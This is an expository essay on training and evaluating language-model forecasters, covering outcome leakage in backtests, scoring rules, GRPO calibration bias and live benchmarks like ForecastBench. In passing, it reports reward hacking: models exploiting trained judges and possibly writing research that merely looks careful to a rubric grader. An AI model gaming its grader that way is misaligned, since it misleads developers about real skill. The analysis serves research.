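A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer, even when its wording does not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest made in 2025 could include this question only because the answer was already known to be no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not yet have been confirmed. A model that can tell the backtest dates from 2025 can infer the answer from that alone. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at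 least 10% in another.

The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. This doesn't correct the bias in questions made from news, since newspapers report what happened and rarely mention what didn't. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened. Similarly, the question about Ukraine's prime minister reveals that parliament will confirm somebody by July 17. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions made from news, without giving it any news, and it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by writing questions only from news published before the outcome.

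Documents can leak outcomes in less obvious ways. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but pages change after publication. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of search results can also reflect later events, even when the pages themselves are old. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

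Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines by using monthly snapshots of news sites, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. The snapshots exclude later edits. The one-month gap gives some protection against news outlets that report an event late, but it also withholds evidence that a real forecaster would have. The software that picks relevant articles is a language model built on Qwen3, which was released in April 2025, after the training events. Its choices could therefore reflect knowledge of what happened, a milder form of the "jan 6" problem. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older ranking models or simple word matching instead, although these give worse search results.

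Wikipedia keeps a timestamped copy of every past version of each article, so it can be used to reconstruct what it said on a given date. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, let a model read articles only as they stood on the forecast date. This was slow and expensive, and it depended on Wikipedia's servers being available. Levy's most successful runs used questions that were still open and rewarded the model for matching the current market price. This also avoids the wait for outcomes, but it trains the model to match the crowd's opinion instead of the outcome.

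Deleting pages suspected of revealing the outcome can also distort the test. Suppose an article predicted the wrong winner before an election and its publisher updated it afterwards. If a filter removes the updated page, the model doesn't get a misleading article that forecasters at the time would have read. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes the model look better than it is.

### Outcomes stored in the weights

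A document filter can't remove what a model has already learned. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its pretraining data ends. In an example from *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose, so it doesn't have to infer the coming rise from a 2021 Federal Reserve statement.

The cutoff dates that developers publish as guidance for users can be wrong by months. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place of their meeting on November 15. They caution that the answer could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

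Alibaba has published no cutoff for Qwen3, the family that both Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues trained. The models usually give October 2023 or June 2024 when asked, but the GPT-4o example shows that such answers are weak evidence. The only firm limit is April 2025, when Alibaba released the weights. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events fall after the cutoff, but their forecast dates run from July 2024 to January 2025, before the release. Some of their test questions may also have resolved before the release. This affects the comparison with the larger Qwen model less, because that model came out at the same time. Chandak and colleagues trained on events up to April 2025 but tested only on later ones, so their test questions are safe from this kind of leak. Afifi and colleagues used events from after the release for both training and testing.

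Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this approach on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions and reported a negative result.

Faint memories do a surprising amount of damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a partly remembered outcome as a pull on the forecast:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

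Here w is 0 if the model remembers nothing of the outcome and 1 if it remembers it fully. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w. The Brier score is the square of that error, so the leak lowers the score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The distortion is largest for surprising events that received heavy coverage, which are also the events where real foresight would be most impressive.

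A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions in the same way, but used only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older questions and would have failed the check, because models have fresher background knowledge about events close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage, however many questions are used. They propose looking for a sudden jump exactly at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with one known to be free of leakage. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the simple check would have flagged.

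A leak in a test produces a score that the model can't repeat on real questions. A leak in training affects what the model learns, because rollouts that draw on memory tend to score higher than those that reason from the evidence, so the update reinforces recall. The resulting model may do badly on questions about the future, where it has nothing to recall. Contaminated training questions are still less dangerous than contaminated test questions, because a clean test would reveal this failure.

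### When training itself reveals the future

Even a clean set of questions can leak answers during training. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains first on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries before it. The first reward has already taught the model who won the election. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then always answers just after training on the preceding events, so it only practices predicting a short way ahead.

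Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single project, and their final run made five passes through the data. From the second pass on, the model had already received rewards for every outcome, whatever the order. A single pass, as in the runs by Turtel and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues, limits how much a model can learn about particular events, but it also gets less out of each question.

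### The supply of unseen history

Replaying past events removes the wait for each answer, but new usable events still accumulate only as time passes. An event is fully safe to use only if it happened after the model's cutoff, so some events that were safe for an older model are not safe for one with a later cutoff. For example, the questions that Turtel and colleagues wrote about late 2024 can't safely be used to train a model whose pretraining data runs into 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, which leaves fewer months of unseen events when a new model is released.

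The length of this unseen period also limits how far ahead a model can practise forecasting. If a model's cutoff was eight months ago, no replay can test it on a question that takes a year to resolve. Neither more computing power nor a better question generator removes this limit.

Developers can write more questions about the same months, but each extra question tends to add less new information. The recipe from Thinking Machines has 5,232 questions about only 869 events. A football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid accounts for three of the questions, one for each possible result. The recipe therefore puts all the questions about an event in either the training set or the test set, and drops the 49 events that were open across the date dividing the two sets.

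Different events can also share a cause, such as an election or a war. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that n equally correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the correlation between any two observations. If it is only 0.01, then 5,000 questions are worth about 98 independent ones, and 50,000 are worth just under 100. Real questions are not equally correlated, and a court case in Delhi has almost nothing to do with a football match in Paris. The formula applies best to whatever the questions do have in common.

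Paleka and colleagues use a toy example to show how this common part can mislead. A hidden coin toss decides whether a series of later coins will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Before the hidden toss, each later coin has a 50% chance of heads, and forecasting 50% earns an average log score of −0.69, where values closer to zero are better. A forecaster who always says two thirds scores −0.64 if the hidden toss favors heads and −0.87 if it favors tails. They use this to explain how an overconfident forecaster can win a contest, but it also applies to training. Training on a single period rewards the model for betting on the result of that period's hidden toss, and adding thousands more questions from the same period reinforces that bet. The remedy is to train and test on several separate periods, which requires more history.

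This ceiling has not stopped progress yet. Chandak and colleagues trained a model from Meta's Llama family on subsets of different sizes, and its scores on later questions kept improving up to the full set of about 52,000 training questions, all of which resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. Learning general habits, such as when to be unsure and which evidence to trust, may require variety more than a long stretch of history. Their final run made five passes with eight forecasts per question, producing about 2.2 million marked forecasts, not far below DeepSeek's total. Replay therefore provides plenty of marks, but new periods of history remain scarce.

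The record of those periods may also become harder to access. Chandak and colleagues report that Reuters and the Associated Press already block the collection of their articles, and many established outlets began to do so in 2025.

### Models that stop in an earlier year

A developer can get more unseen events by moving the cutoff back instead of waiting for more history to accumulate. By the end of 2026, a model whose training text ends in 2013 has about thirteen years of unseen events. The developer could train it on questions that take five years to resolve, and on several elections and economic cycles.

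Such models have been built mainly for research in economics and finance. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 100 billion tokens. In a financial forecasting test, models that had seen text from after the forecast date earned significantly higher returns than models that hadn't, so even models this small learn enough about later events to distort a backtest. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the largest model in the families with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024 has 4 billion weights. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) accordingly describe the accuracy of their own dated models as a conservative lower bound on what can be predicted.

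In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went much further back by training a 13-billion-weight model only on English texts published before 1931. One of their aims is to study how forecasting improves with model size and worsens over longer horizons. As a first step, they measured how well the model predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and the decline then levelled off. They have not yet rewarded the model for its forecasts.

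An early cutoff has two drawbacks. The first is that the model is less capable. Levine and colleagues also trained a model of the same design on modern web text, and it did better on average, even after they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. Part of the reason is that the old texts exist only on paper. With ordinary scanning software, training on them was only 30% as efficient as training on versions typed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than current ones, so training with rewards would have much less good reasoning to strengthen.

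The cutoff is also hard to enforce. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the 1930 model can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, including the later division of Germany. Such facts can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library records. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to teach theirs to hold a conversation, which added more modern influence. A cutoff only a few years back would avoid the scanning problem and leave far more text to learn from. But the developer would still have to pretrain a large model from scratch on older data and show that what it learned about forecasting carries over to a current model.

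## Rewarding a probability when the event happens only once

A replayed event has a yes-or-no outcome, but a forecaster has to state a probability. Nobody can check that probability directly, because the true chance can't be observed. A developer therefore needs to turn each outcome into a reward that, over many events, is highest for honest probabilities.

### Scores that make honesty pay

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading probabilities under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one. Let p be the forecast and q the true chance. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². On average:

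expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from the event's randomness, which no forecaster can reduce. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the lowest (best) expected score. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and values closer to zero are better. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) in p. The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score peaks at p = q and the log score is proper too. The two scores differ most near certainty. If a model gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.98 and its log score is −4.6. At 99.99% the Brier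 score hardly changes, but the log score falls to −9.2, and at 100% it is minus infinity.

Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose a developer penalizes the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the model minimizes its penalty by claiming certainty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in *ALPHABET*. To avoid infinite penalties, developers may compute the log score as if the forecast had given the actual outcome a probability of at least 0.001. If an event's true chance is 0.0005, a forecast of zero then gets the same score as the honest forecast when the event happens, and a slightly better score when it doesn't. The Brier score doesn't need this floor because its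 penalties are always finite.

### How little one event teaches

A proper score favors honest forecasts only on average, and it can take many events for the advantage to show. Take the forecasts of 70% and 60% again, with a true chance of 70%. The 70% forecast scores better by 0.07 if the event happens (0.09 against 0.16) and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't (0.49 against 0.36). Its expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the standard deviation of that advantage on one event is about 0.092, roughly nine times as large.

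The standard error of an average over n independent events is 0.092 ÷ √n. For the expected lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, n must be about 340. In general:

events needed = 16 × q(1 − q) ÷ (gap between the forecasts)²

Separating 70% from 69% in this way takes about 34,000 independent events. If the events have the correlation of 0.01 used earlier, then no matter how many there are, they provide no more information than 100 independent events, which is too few even for the ten-point gap.

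Extra rollouts on the same question don't remove this noise, because they all share one outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. In three rollouts the model weighs the evidence carefully and answers 30%, while in a fourth it misreads an article and answers 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the careful rollouts get −0.49 each and the careless one gets −0.01. The group's mean is −0.37, so the careless rollout scores 0.36 above it, and the update makes every token of the misreading more likely. If the event doesn't happen, the careless rollout scores 0.54 below the mean. Over many such events, training discourages the misreading, but in about 30% of them the update reinforces it.

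In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined whether outcomes reveal faulty reasoning, using 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with a verified error, such as overstated evidence or illogical reasoning, picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without one. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal faulty reasoning. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because 30 outcomes are too few to detect a moderate difference. An error can also make a probability worse without moving it across 50%, so counting right picks would miss it.

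### Why standard GRPO drifts towards certainty

Noise slows learning but leaves its average direction correct. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the direction itself.

Suppose the model makes two forecasts on a question, one slightly above p and one slightly below, at p + e and p − e. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the higher forecast beats the lower one by 4e(1 − p) if the event happens and loses by 4ep if it doesn't. The expected difference is:

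q × 4e(1 − p) − (1 − q) × 4ep = 4e(q − p)

This is positive when the model's forecasts are too low, negative when they are too high, and zero when p equals q. Training on the raw difference therefore moves the forecasts to the true chance and keeps them there.

Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the two rewards, which is half the distance between them. The better forecast therefore gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart the rewards were. The higher forecast gets +1 with chance q and −1 with chance 1 − q, so the expected push is 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on the current forecast p. If the true chance is 70%, the upward push is 0.4 whether the model now forecasts 50%, 70% or 95%, and it stops only when the forecast can go no higher. If the true chance is below 50%, the forecast drifts to zero in the same way.

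For example, at a forecast of 90%, the higher rollout gains 0.4e when the event happens but loses 3.6e when it doesn't. The rare large loss should make the model less confident, but the division shrinks it to the size of the frequent small gain.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derived this bias for larger groups and measured it in two experiments. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a hidden rate of yes answers, and a tiny model that could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With standard GRPO, the model ended up answering 1% or 99% in every category, with a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory data to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The calibration error was 0.292 with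 the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the division hardly changed the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The older algorithm PPO, which has no such division, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

Ye and colleagues extended the theory to questions with several possible answers. When a group is large, the division makes the model aim at a distorted set of probabilities, in which each outcome's true chance has been divided by the spread of the rewards under that outcome. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score and forecasts that lie close together, this works out as:

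distorted target = qp ÷ (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

A model that correctly forecasts 70% is therefore pushed toward 84%. Once its forecast reaches 84%, the target becomes 93%, and then 97%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, it made the forecasts too extreme under both the Brier and the log score, while the top choice was correct about as often as before.

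The bias may also explain a discouraging result from Levy, who trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and tossed a weighted coin, so that a problem with the answer 60 had a target of 100 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. Answering 60 still gave the highest average reward. After 512 problems, the model solved about 75% in the first version, 65% in the second, and about 67.5% in a third that rewarded only correct formatting, so the model had learned nothing useful from the coin tosses. Levy attributed this to noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the experiments had kept the division and that this weakens their results. With the division, even unlimited data would push an answer of 60 towards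 100.

### An early test on prediction-market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, who also wrote *Future-as-Label*, tried GRPO without the division on real events before Bereket and Leskovec published their explanation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. A second set of runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions (the paper's conclusion gives 90,000). The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer without a readable probability got −1, the worst possible score.

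Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. They compared three main algorithms: standard GRPO with four rollouts per question; Modified-GRPO, which left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards; and ReMax, which subtracted a learned estimate of the expected reward and also left out the division.

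Standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that the chance was "almost zero" and answered 0.000. With Modified-GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. The drop fits the theory, but fewer extreme forecasts are not necessarily better. On the 126 later Polymarket questions that Chai and colleagues used for testing, the market gave one side more than 80% on 45% of the questions, and that side won 95% of the time. A forecaster that almost never goes beyond 90% may therefore be underconfident on such questions.

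The fault with Modified-GRPO was that some of its answers switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or broke into fragments. The reward depended on the final number, so a good forecast received the same reward whether the text before it was clear or garbled. Turtel and colleagues added a scorer that penalized nonsense, stray foreign text and missing explanations. With this scorer and the larger set of questions, gibberish became less common but didn't disappear, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

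The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The main comparison was OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time that newer models have long since surpassed.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-weight model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified-GRPO, larger question set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, larger question set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
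| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax's lead over o1 was statistically significant, while Modified-GRPO's narrowly missed significance. With only the 10,000 real questions, ReMax had scored 0.199. The 0.190 score came from both adding questions and pooling seven forecasts, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the added questions.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets. For every question, the model bought one share of "yes" if its probability was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying an extra cent for costs. A winning share pays $1. ReMax made $52 on a total stake of $433, Modified-GRPO made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still profit, because each bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40%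 and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Betting against the market when it was confident did no better than chance.

The market's Brier score roughly measures the luck involved, because it equals the average squared gain or loss on a one-share bet before costs. If the bets were independent, the total over 1,265 bets would have a standard deviation of √(1,265 × 0.151), or about $14. A profit of $52 is hard to explain by luck alone, but the $13 lead over o1 could be luck. Real traders who bought more than a few shares would also move the price against themselves.

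### Several forecasts of the same event

One event can provide several forecasting tasks if the model is asked about it on several dates beforehand. The ALPHABET method does this in Forecast-Dojo, the replay environment described earlier. On each date, the model looks for evidence and states a probability for every possible outcome, and each forecast is later scored separately against the actual outcome. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way and used GRPO without the division.

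They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, and tested it on 230 later events. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so it isn't comparable with the yes-or-no scores above. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, scored 0.624 with the same tools. Training with only one date per event reached 0.668. Using several dates helped early forecasts most, improving the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

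Forecasting the same event from several dates gives the model practice with different amounts of evidence, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck in the outcome. If an unlikely candidate wins, the rewards for all the forecasts about that election depend on the same surprise, and the number of independent outcomes is still 1,028. The extra dates also don't shorten the wait on live questions, since none of the forecasts can be scored until the outcome is known.

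To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it retrieved before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. All of them forecast better from the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one while keeping the articles the same improved the score by much more, about 0.06. The trained model was also better by 0.035 when neither saw any articles. More than half of the 0.06 may therefore come from better default answers, such as less confidence when evidence is missing, and the rest from better reading.

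Adding a notebook that carried the model's notes from one date to the next did not improve the score further, and it was slightly worse at 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest the notebook didn't help because each date's reward covered only that date's forecast, so the model got no reward for notes that improved later forecasts.

### Grading the research before the outcome

A developer can avoid both the luck and the delay by rewarding how the model researched a question. Chai and colleagues did this with a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria. A second language model, GLM-5.2, judged the research against the rubric without seeing the outcome.

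Their forecaster works in segments. In each one, it follows one line of inquiry, then summarizes its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and open questions. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the summary. The judge grades every segment for search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping, using three criteria for each, worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Under probability, for example, the judge checks whether the forecast starts from a sensible anchor, such as how often similar events happen, and whether any change is in proportion to the new evidence. The reward is the average score on a scale from 0 to 1, but a segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets −1.

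The rubric stage used 680 questions, and all training ended before the test questions opened. On the 126 Polymarket questions, the 35-billion-weight model improved in stages:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with summaries | 0.193 |
| After imitating 4,730 screened segments | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards with PPO | 0.147 |
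| Market price | 0.134 |

Most of the improvement here came before the rubric rewards. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, most of it came with them. Imitation lowered the score only from 0.198 to 0.192, and rubric rewards with PPO then lowered it to 0.151. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best larger model on the Polymarket questions, scored 0.153, and one event turning out differently could have reversed the difference.

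How the judge assigned marks also mattered. When Chai and colleagues gave one mark to a whole attempt, without summaries or segments, PPO lowered the untrained model's accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 70% to 65%. GRPO still improved the model under the same conditions.

Chai and colleagues prove that marks for single segments can give less noisy updates than outcomes do, with the same average direction, if each mark equals the change in the expected final reward during that segment. Their rubric measures general quality instead, and they haven't shown that the judge's marks meet this condition. A model could learn to write research that looks careful to the judge without forecasting any better, much as DeepSeek saw models exploit trained judges during long runs. At five questions per update, the rubric stage lasted only about 136 updates, which left little time for such exploits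 to develop.

The rubric also lets the model use market odds as evidence. In one published example, the model had to predict whether a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. It raised its probability from 4% to 94% after reading about the plot and finding a high "yes" price on Polymarket. Its forecasts may therefore be close to the market's partly because it saw the market's odds.

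### Market prices as interim targets

The reward can also come directly from a market price, as in Levy's runs on questions that were still open. The runs used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, each with a short news summary. Forecasts were graded by their expected log score, using the market price in place of the true chance. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from −1.66 to about −0.42, while Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. Models two and five times as large reached about the same score as the small one, so Levy concluded that the summaries were now limiting the scores. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

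Levy didn't compare these forecasts with what later happened. The trained models also relied too heavily on their summaries. One summary contained the false claim that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down under the market's rules, and the model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was close to zero.

Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting bias in exchange for less noise. Outcomes are authoritative but noisy, while prices are much steadier but can be wrong because few people trade, or because traders copy each other or share a mistake. By the formulas above, a model that perfectly matches a price five points away from a true chance of 70% loses only 0.0025 in expected Brier score. Detecting a five-point error from outcomes takes more than 1,300 independent events. Training on prices therefore works well for a model that is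 often wrong by 20 points, but poorly for one that is already about as good as the market.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly recommends using prices alongside outcomes, with less weight on markets that have few participants. The simplest mixture gives a weight w to the squared distance from the price m and the rest to the Brier score. The model then earns most on average by stating:

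p = (1 − w)q + wm

If the true chance is 70%, the market price is 60%, and the outcome and price have equal weight, the model earns the highest expected reward by answering 65%. The mixture halves the noise from the outcome, but it also leaves the model's answer off by half of the market's error. A developer could start with a high weight on prices and lower it as the model improves.

Training could also reward a forecast based on later market prices. A January forecast about a December event could receive its first reward from February's price, which reflects another month of news. This would shorten the wait from eleven months to one, but only for questions that enough people trade.

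## Forecasting events that have not yet happened

A developer can also train a model on questions that are still open and wait for the outcomes. The answers cannot leak, because nobody knows them yet.

### A daily training cycle

*FutureWorld* keeps this wait to about a day. Every evening at 20:00 it selects 500 questions that should resolve by the next evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once, and it makes four forecasts per question. The software stores each rollout, and at 20:30 the following evening it looks up the outcomes, gives every stored forecast its negative Brier score as a reward, and updates the weights with GRPO. By then the model has already answered the next batch, so each update uses forecasts from a version that is only one update old, which largely avoids training on outdated rollouts.

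About 36% of the questions had no outcome at the scheduled time, because a source published late or the event was postponed. *FutureWorld* discards these questions, although some would resolve within days. That leaves about 320 questions and 1,290 marked forecasts a day, or roughly 10,300 in an eight-day run.

In the experiments, three small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights trained for eight days on two GPUs. Nine versions of each model, one saved before training and one after each day, then answered the same 500 questions on a single day. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from version to version. This is weaker evidence than 500 independent questions would give, because events on the same day are affected by the same weather and market movements.

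A separate test had up to 50 questions a day, including multiple-choice and numerical ones. All three models improved on it, and some beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search on some days. But GPT-5.4's score fell from 47 to 22 out of 100 within three days, so beating it on one day means little. The models could also read prediction markets while searching, so they may have partly learned to look up the odds.

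Replaying past events provides more questions than a live run. At 320 usable questions a day, a live run needs 16 days to collect as many events as Turtel and colleagues replayed, and more than five months to match the 52,000 questions of Chandak and colleagues. However, a model in a live run trains with access to the open web, without the filters that replay uses to remove leaks, which also remove legitimate evidence. *FutureWorld* doesn't include a run on the same number of past events, so it can't show which method teaches more per question.

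The one-day horizon was a design choice that keeps the forecasts used in each update recent. If questions took three weeks to resolve, each daily update would use forecasts the model made about 21 updates earlier.

### How a live test works

Testing on open questions has the same advantage over backtesting, but it also involves the same wait for outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the best-known live test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

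Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. These often concern one-off events, which the Institute considers a better test of human-like judgment.

A new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. It must wait 50 days to join the main leaderboard, which also includes market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, traces this rule to the Institute's study of how rankings settle. After 50 days, the stability of rankings on market questions had largely leveled off, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter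 stayed there. A developer who changes a system therefore waits about seven weeks to learn whether its rank on the main leaderboard improved.

The human comparison is much older. On July 21, 2024, 39 superforecasters each made one set of forecasts, and 57 of the market questions they answered have since resolved. Today's systems answer different questions, so the benchmark compares both groups with the market:

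adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 on those 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The minus sign means that they beat the market. The leaderboard then converts this into an index on which 100 is perfect foresight and answering 50% every time scores about 50:

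index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C, the market's average Brier score over all the benchmark's market questions, was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026, so the superforecasters' index was 75.6. This extrapolation assumes that superforecasters would beat the market on today's questions by as much as they did in 2024.

C changes as questions resolve, so index values from different dates aren't comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen by 4.7 points because the market had done worse on the newer questions. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

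### Level with the best humans

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The closest was from Cassi AI, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These figures can't prove equality, since a test on a small sample can also miss a real difference.

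On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The Institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the evidence better supports parity than an AI lead.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval, in which current human professionals and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Ten professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see what the professionals wrote. Metaculus selects the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't put a bot on the team. It then combines each side's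 forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
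| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 0.3% less. The summer interval is wide enough that either side could be several points better. Individual professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

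### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*, which argues that ForecastBench compares constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. In practice, they work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate than individuals.

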